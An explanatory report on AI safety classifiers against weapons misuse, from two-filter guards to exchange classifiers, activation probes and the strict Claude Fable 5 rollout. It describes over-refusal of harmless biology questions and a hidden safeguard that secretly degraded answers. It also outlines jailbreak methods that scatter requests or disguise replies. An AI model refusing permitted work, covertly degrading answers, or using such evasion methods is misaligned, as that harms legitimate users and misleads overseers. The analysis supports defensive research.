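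| Robustness test | Bug bounty, over 3,000 hours | Replayed bug-bounty prompts | 5,681 held-out attack attempts |

The best-known results are in the last column, including the rise in the share of attacks refused from 14% without classifiers to over 95% with them. "Held-out" means that the attacks used techniques and rewritings that the researchers had kept out of the training data. But all the attacks were attempts to get answers to the same ten questions, and nobody adjusted them in response to blocks. So the version that human red-teamers had tested was unusable, and the usable one had at that point been through only automated tests.

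The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points over 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. This figure is the increase over Claude's existing refusal rate, although later descriptions, including *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call 0.38% the system's refusal rate.

False alarms were more common in chemistry. On 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. The guard might therefore interrupt research chemists regularly but students only rarely.

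Sharma and colleagues estimated, from the prices of Anthropic's models, that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In their sample of traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. Since both classifiers came from the same model, the input classifier accounted for almost all of the extra cost. Instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the guard, with no fine-tuning, cost more, caused more refusals and stopped fewer attacks than the classifiers did.

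### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to pass eight questions in order. According to Anthropic, the 339 people who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt, over more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and a second to be borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Its 2026 summary says that a "bug bounty program" found one universal jailbreak. That phrase must refer to the public demonstration, because the earlier invited programme found none.

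According to Anthropic, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After seven answers, the eighth still took at least three more hours. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers also had less detail on average than those of a helpful-only model. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so we can't tell from this how much more they could have extracted.

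Fifty hours is about a week's work for a skilled person, which is a real but modest obstacle. The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have retrained them after the first break.

Anthropic tested such repairs on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bug bounty, split by date. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks and trained the classifier on them. The attack success rate on the newer prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the false-positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

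### In service with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers on a public model with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The rules now had a middle category for uses that were relevant to the threat but could be legitimate, and vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

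These classifiers were smaller than the ones in the public demonstration, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. Of the successful attacks saved from the bug bounty, the new system blocked 98.3% and the old one 93.1%. That comparison is biased towards the new system, because the attackers had shaped their prompts to beat an early version. Another round of human attacks was a better check. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the updated classifiers, and the testing moved to Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release. This and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had fixes for them.

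In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that false alarms had fallen to a tenth of their level when the company first described the classifiers, and to half their level at the launch of Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a comparison in which a system with separate input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic.

The two-filter design had largely solved the problem that made the prototype unusable, but each filter saw only part of the exchange. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak serious enough to make the company restructure its safeguards. The 2026 system dropped the output filter that read replies without their prompts.

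## Exchange classifiers in 2026: reading the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's two-filter system failed mainly because neither filter judged the request and the reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two ways attackers exploited this. Some scattered a harmful request through a long, mostly harmless context, so that it was pieced together only when Claude began to answer. Others got Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

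Both methods tend to make Claude less capable, probably because it has to handle the disguise as well as the task. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on the GPQA Diamond science questions under two attacks that combined scattering with a disguised reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The researchers were more concerned about the difference between the two attacks, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers Claude's accuracy even less.

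They made three changes in turn and paid people to attack the system after each one.

### One classifier for both sides

The first change replaced both filters with a single exchange classifier. Like the old input classifier, it first judges the prompt before Claude writes anything. While Claude writes, it checks the reply in small batches of tokens, judging each batch together with everything before it. It therefore checks a scattered request again when Claude starts to piece it together, and it can compare a coded reply with the message that set up the code.

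The classifier stores its calculations for the text it has already processed, so each batch of a few words requires new computation only for the new tokens.

Anthropic reused its usual input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, running it on replies as well as prompts. It dropped the old output classifier, which it could have kept as an extra layer, to keep the design simple. The guard still needed 50% more compute, because the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku.

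### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

The second change was a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Because a false alarm at the first stage no longer blocks the answer, Anthropic could set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its saved attacks. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts.

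An earlier Anthropic study from 2025, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

Total cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* · cost of stage 2

Here *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. The formula leaves out harmful traffic because there is so little of it.

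In the 2026 cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. If the first uses 1 unit on every exchange and the second uses 3 units on a tenth of them, the cascade averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange. The first stage then accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Any further large reduction in compute had to come from the first stage.

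The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from changes other than the two-stage design. Anthropic had also moved to a newer second-stage model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the surrounding software more efficient. It attributes a threefold reduction to the new second-stage model alone.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade could slightly outperform its best classifier, because the weak first stage cleared some harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged by mistake. They did not expect this advantage to hold reliably against real attackers, who could search for prompts that the weak classifier confidently rates as harmless. Those prompts would never reach the strong classifier.

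### An activation probe as the first stage

The third change was to replace the cheap classifier with an activation probe. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The next layer uses them, and the system then normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

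*p*ₜ = *σ*(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

The list of activations at token *t* is *ψ*ₜ, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The raw score *z*ₜ, called a logit, can be any number. The function *σ* converts it to *p*ₜ, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%. Anthropic joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one list, because probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

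The probe adds very little computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small language model used as a separate guard, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Scores from single tokens are noisy. In training, the researchers therefore averaged each logit with the 15 before it:

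*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens in a row have a logit of −4 and the next has a logit of 6, the last token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 is about −3.4, or roughly 3%. Stopping a reply therefore takes a run of high scores rather than one odd word. Of the window lengths the researchers tried, about 16 tokens worked best.

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces this average and blends each new score into a running value. The system then stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

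### Why a harmless opening should not score as half harmful

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a streaming guard needs a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same hundred words about setting up a school chemistry lab. In one, the user then asks how to make a nerve agent and the model answers, so that exchange is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0.

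If training gives every token equal weight and the two cases are equally common, the probe's best prediction for the shared opening is 0.5. That is a sensible forecast of how the exchange will end but a poor basis for blocking, because the opening contains nothing harmful. To avoid blocking ordinary chemistry, an operator would have to set the threshold above the scores it receives, and more attacks would probably get through.

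The researchers' solution was to weight the tokens unequally:

Loss = Σ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), summed over *t* = 16, …, *T*

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*), with the sum over all scored positions *s*

BCE is the penalty Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier in 2025, and *y* is the label of the exchange. The weights *w*ₜ come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest scores get most of the weight, and the temperature *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on them.

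In an invented exchange, the smoothed logits are −4 and −4 in the opening, then 3. The table shows the total penalty under each scheme.

| True label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weighting penalises the probe heavily for its reasonably low scores on the opening. The softmax weights nearly remove that penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the final score is a false alarm that could have cut off the reply, and the softmax weights roughly triple the penalty for it.

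The loss on a harmful exchange is low only if the probe gives high scores to at least one stretch of it. If every token has a logit of −4, for example, the tokens have equal weights and the loss is about 4.

Sharma and colleagues had used the cumulative maximum instead. When the 2026 team trained probes both ways, the ones trained with the softmax loss let fewer attacks through. Smoothing and softmax weighting also worked better together than either did alone.

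### How well probes work

Anthropic first tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data.

With every guard set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the lightweight first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also raised more false alarms than either classifier on harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback in a guard that deals with chemistry and biology.

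Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, even though that combination takes more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier differed more in how they ranked attacks by apparent harmfulness than the two classifiers did, so averaging could correct some of each one's mistakes.

These were saved attacks, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The researchers also limited the data to 20,000 tokens per exchange, which isn't especially long. The average input in Anthropic's 2025 traffic sample was nearly as long.

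Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has better evidence on long inputs. Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. It compared a simple probe that averages over the whole input, a more complex one that looks for the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a guard. The table shows the share of attacks each one missed.

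| Type of attack | Simple averaging probe | Ten-token-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack because the harmful request was a tiny part of the input. The window probe solved that problem even though its training data contained no long inputs. It also wrongly flagged fewer short, harmless security questions than Flash did (6.7% against 14.1%). But it missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash, and about twice as many requests that another model had disguised.

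Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal representations than its final output. Google's results give some reason to doubt that this makes probes hard to evade, because one disguise hid four in ten attacks from a probe. The two companies trained different probes on different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but Google's result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Anthropic's argument.

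The studies agree more closely about cascades. Google found that its window probe and Flash together made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google's cascade flags a prompt on the probe's score alone if that score is high enough, and uses Flash only for scores in the middle. Anthropic's cascade gets a second score for every exchange that the probe marks as suspicious.

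### The production system

In Anthropic's final design, the probe monitors every exchange while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system calls a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe's logit is 2, which suggests an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier's is −3, which suggests 5%. The final logit is −0.25, or about 44%. The classifier's score has halved the probe's estimate, and the user may never know that the probe's estimate was higher.

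In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a guard scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. In the units of the earlier example, and ignoring the probe's own compute, the system uses 0.055 × 3, or about 0.17 units. This is about an eighth of the 1.3 units for the previous cascade, consistent with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

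| System | Cost relative to the two-filter guard | High-risk flaws per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the cost column is the new guard's cost as a share of the old guard's. Anthropic estimates that the new guard would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude if it were guarding Claude Opus 4 traffic.

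The compute savings are the best-supported result in the table because they depend on how rarely the system calls the more compute-intensive classifier, not on how hard anyone tried to break the system.

The design went into service in the first half of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has kept changing its guards since. In an October 2026 update on its safety goals, it mentions bug bounties against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons, all between April 20 and September 11, so the January figures may not describe the guard in use today.

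### Why the old system has two refusal rates

Anthropic's public summary says the production system cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table implies a much smaller improvement, because it lists the two-filter system's refusal rate as 0.073%.

The two figures for the old design come from different versions of it and different measurements. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals caused by Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons version. They chose its thresholds under fairly loose limits on false alarms, allowing it to refuse up to 5% of single-turn WildChat queries.

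The 0.073% comes from a later version that Anthropic built for the 2026 comparison. It covered all four types of weapon, but the researchers set its thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. They measured refusals over its first week on production traffic. Wider rules would normally cause more refusals, so the stricter limit on false alarms probably explains much of the drop.

Against the fairer baseline of 0.073%, the improvement is about a third. The production system refuses 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, which is slightly more than either of the two systems before it. The paper counts every refusal, so some of those queries may be harmful, although Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a rate "on harmless queries".

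### How strong the robustness evidence is

To compare how well the systems resist attack, Anthropic divided the number of high-risk flaws in each system by the number of queries attackers had sent it, because some systems faced many more queries than others. A flaw is high-risk if one attack gets answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

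| System | High-risk flaws | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the old filters, but the counts are small enough for luck to explain the gap. The two systems had 15 flaws between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined queries. If they were equally strong and every query were an independent attempt, each flaw would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier. We would expect it to have between three and four of the 15. The probability of two or fewer is:

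Σ C(15, *k*) · 0.245^*k* · 0.755^(15−*k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2 ≈ 0.25

Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the old filters, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in four.

The production system's result is just as uncertain. Its rate of one flaw in 198,000 queries is the lowest in the table, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 flaws per thousand queries. The old system's rate of 0.01871 is well inside that interval.

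The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems as a group, all of which read replies in context. Together they had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old filters, a gap this large in their favour would arise about one time in 22. This is reasonable evidence that the general approach helps, but it cannot show which of the three is the most robust.

All of these calculations treat the queries as independent, but one skilled attacker can send thousands of them and turn a single idea into several successful reports. The true uncertainty is therefore larger.

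The attack campaigns also differed systematically in the model under attack. The old filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic argues that the difference in models matters little because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid less than before for attacks that answered only some of the questions. In the later campaigns, sending a query no longer used up credits. This may have encouraged more careless queries, which would lower the number of flaws per thousand queries even if the guard had not improved. Better practice material and larger rewards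 would tend to have the opposite effect, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic also reports that attackers took 30 hours to find the production system's only flaw, longer than they took to find the first flaw in any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if all the systems are equally hard to break.

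The newer designs also did better against universal jailbreaks. Participants found four attacks on the old filters that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took 27 hours on average. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No participant found an attack that got the model behind the cascade to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

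Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic does not report whether the experts who broke the cascade also tried to break this system, which would be a more informative test. The 2025 prototype also survived its bug bounty, but the public broke a more usable version within a week.

### What counts as an exchange

Anthropic's exchange classifier reads each reply in the context of the full conversation, not just the latest prompt. If someone splits a dangerous procedure across five messages, the classifier can read all five by the time Claude answers the last one.

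The classifier may still fail to recognise the procedure. Anthropic doesn't give a separate result for attacks of this kind. In the production system, the classifier also runs only on exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, and Google's results suggest that probes can be weak on multi-turn attacks.

The guard cannot connect a user's separate chats. If the same person asks for each of the five pieces in a new conversation, the guard classifies each exchange separately and may correctly classify each one as harmless.

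It also protects only the traffic that Anthropic sends through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, in a safety assessment, the company had left out the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

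## Claude Fable 5: strict classifiers in a public product

The guard that Anthropic described in January 2026 screened for help with a few kinds of weapons and refused about one query in 2,000. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered most of biology. Within a day, users complained that the model wouldn't discuss cancer.

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which selected organisations can use with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release generally without those safeguards, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. One classifier therefore covered offensive cybersecurity. Another screened for distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

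The third area was biology and chemistry, where Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic decided to flag most requests in both subjects for the time being.

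An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so that figure can't be compared with the January system's rate per query. It also includes both correct blocks and false alarms, and it averages over all users, from a programmer who might never see the notice to a biologist who might see it in every chat.

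Early evidence on robustness was fairly good. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

### What a false alarm costs when another model answers

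When a classifier flags a harmless question, rerouting gives the user an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, whereas an ordinary guard would give no answer. The two models' answers hardly differ for a question from a school textbook, but they can differ a lot for difficult work. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. Rerouting makes a strict filter more tolerable for users, which probably makes providers more willing to use one.

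After a flagged request causes a switch to the Opus model, Anthropic's apps stay on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to the help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may set off the classifier again because the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

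Rerouting is automatic in the apps but not on the API, where developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic now charges developers for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifier blocks, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage, and it says false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

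Rerouting also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret, because a test of Fable 5 may partly be a test of Opus 4.8. Vals AI, an independent tester that runs public and private benchmarks, dealt with this by publishing two sets of scores, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

| Test | Opus 4.8's answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
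| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Counting Opus 4.8's fallback answers hardly changes the overall index, but on GPQA Diamond it moves Fable 5 from 94th place to second. If both scores come from the same answers, the gap of about 38 points consists of questions that the guard blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right. In that case, the guard blocked at least about 38% of the test. The higher score describes what people get in the app and the lower one what developers get without a fallback, so neither measures how much science Fable 5 itself knows.

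Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It counted those answers in Fable 5's score, so Fable 5's first place there partly reflects answers from Opus 4.8. A tester could easily miss the substitution. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the testers separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group and 17.6% for the second. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% when tested by itself. The rerouted tasks may have been harder, so the difference between the two groups is only a rough measure of what users lost.

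### Harmless questions that set off the filter

Many of the reported false alarms involved basic biology. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger one. A writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) lists other bug reports, including one from a user who wanted help editing a security architect's résumé.

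*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small user-run test, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
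| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions when tested separately, so Fable 5's guard almost certainly blocked the 43 that went unanswered. The 36% block rate means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. The tester also emphasizes that the guard blocked school biology more often than virology, but 15 questions per subject is too few to establish that difference. Only four of those 30 questions got through, all about virology, which would happen about one time in 20 if every question were equally likely to get through.

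The zero for computer security is more surprising, because Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. MMLU's questions are about concepts, so the cybersecurity classifier may have reacted mainly to practical tasks.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier that flagged the giraffe question was correctly applying its rules, but the rules were too broad. A more accurate classifier would have enforced the same rules, so Anthropic had to rewrite them.

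### Did chat history or memory trigger it?

The breadth of the rules can't explain why the guard reacted to "hello!". Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported this as a bug in Claude Code. According to his report, which Claburn quotes, nearly every session he opened went to Opus 4.8 immediately, even one in which he had typed only "hello!" and Claude Code had not yet read any files or called any tools.

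According to IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, several unnamed observers guessed that the guard scored a user's earlier conversations and profile as well as the current message. The site notes that Anthropic had not given full technical details. The product's own notice probably encouraged the guessing. A complaint reposted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* quotes the notice as saying that the safeguards had "flagged something in this session", which doesn't tell the user what was flagged.

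Famulare's session had no history, so his report is poor evidence that conversation history set off the guard. The session did contain text he hadn't typed, because a coding tool sends the model instructions and tool descriptions before the user's first message. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, takes his report to show that words in this text can set off the guard, including the names of the servers that connect Claude to outside tools. For someone who models diseases, those names could easily contain biological terms.

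That explanation is plausible but still an inference. The MMLU test gives it some indirect support. Each question ran in a separate Claude Code process, and all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics passed the classifiers, so the tool's standard opening text can't have been enough by itself to trigger a block. Something particular to Famulare's set-up or account was probably involved. To tell which, someone would have to send "hello!" from his account with the extra tools removed, and then from a new account with the same tools.

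Anthropic has since confirmed part of what users suspected, saying in its help article on Fable 5 that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services. Memory can carry details from earlier chats, so an old conversation about a virus could in principle trigger the guard on a later, unrelated question. The article dates from after the launch and also covers Fable 5.1, so it doesn't prove that the guard worked this way on June 9, though it probably did.

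There is much less evidence for the claim about user profiles. Anthropic mentions "factoring in a range of account trust signals" in a separate help article, but that article is about a later model, Opus 5, and describes this as part of the work to reduce false alarms. The article doesn't show that Fable 5's classifiers scored anyone's profile in June.

Anthropic's exchange classifiers already evaluated a reply in the context of the whole conversation, and memory extends that context beyond a single chat. The guard receives only what the memory feature has saved, so it doesn't monitor a user's conversations as a whole.

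### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that operated without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card, a long technical document published with the model, that it would reduce the quality of answers to requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its methods included modifying the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

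The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and critics argued that it would interfere with academic research and make the model hard to trust. Anthropic dropped the secrecy the day after the launch. Flagged requests of this kind would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation and apology. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

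Hiding a safeguard has some security benefit, because a visible block shows an attacker which wording failed. But users who get a worse answer without a notice don't know there is a false alarm to report, so outsiders had no practical way to check Anthropic's claim that false alarms were rare. A hidden safeguard would also have distorted benchmarks more than rerouting does, because testers could not have separated out the affected answers.

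### Why Anthropic accepts false alarms

Anthropic made the visible classifiers strict on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A jailbreak that barely gets past them will then usually reach something in the margin, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

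Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the margin worked as intended, because the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But outsiders saw the model do something Anthropic had promised to block, and the distinction between the margin and the real danger didn't prevent a shutdown of more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but causes more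 false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic defended its strictness in biology more fully, explaining that harmless and harmful work can look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. People who want to misuse the model can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic judged that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, while a false alarm would frustrate users and give them an answer from a weaker model.

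The company's stronger argument for the broad filter was that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 was not much worse off than if Anthropic had never released Fable 5, and everyone else gained a stronger model. But this justifies the broad filter only until a narrower one is ready.

### From the August update to the November pause

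For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly pass the classifier. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology.

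Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions in its report on Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1. This is probably the same improvement reported in August. Fable 5.1 still made odd mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes requests to log in to a cloud server that were flagged as high-risk and sent to Opus 4.8, even though Fable itself had set up the account.

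Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, early testing in Anthropic's own products showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

These figures also give a rough idea of where the remaining problem was. If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks fell into those two categories, and *c* is the share that concerned cybersecurity, then:

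0.60*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*) = 0.55

This gives *c* = 0.75, so about three quarters of the blocks were for cybersecurity. For biology, an 85% cut followed by a 40% cut would leave 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09, about 9% of the launch level, if Fable 5.1 started from the August level and people kept asking the same kinds of questions.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. The 55% drop in blocks can't confirm this, because a higher threshold would also reduce blocks. The block count includes correct blocks, so false alarms may have fallen by a different percentage.

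Three weeks later, in his November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back newer models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models and that the delays have been costly. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the safeguards aren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. In his essay, Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

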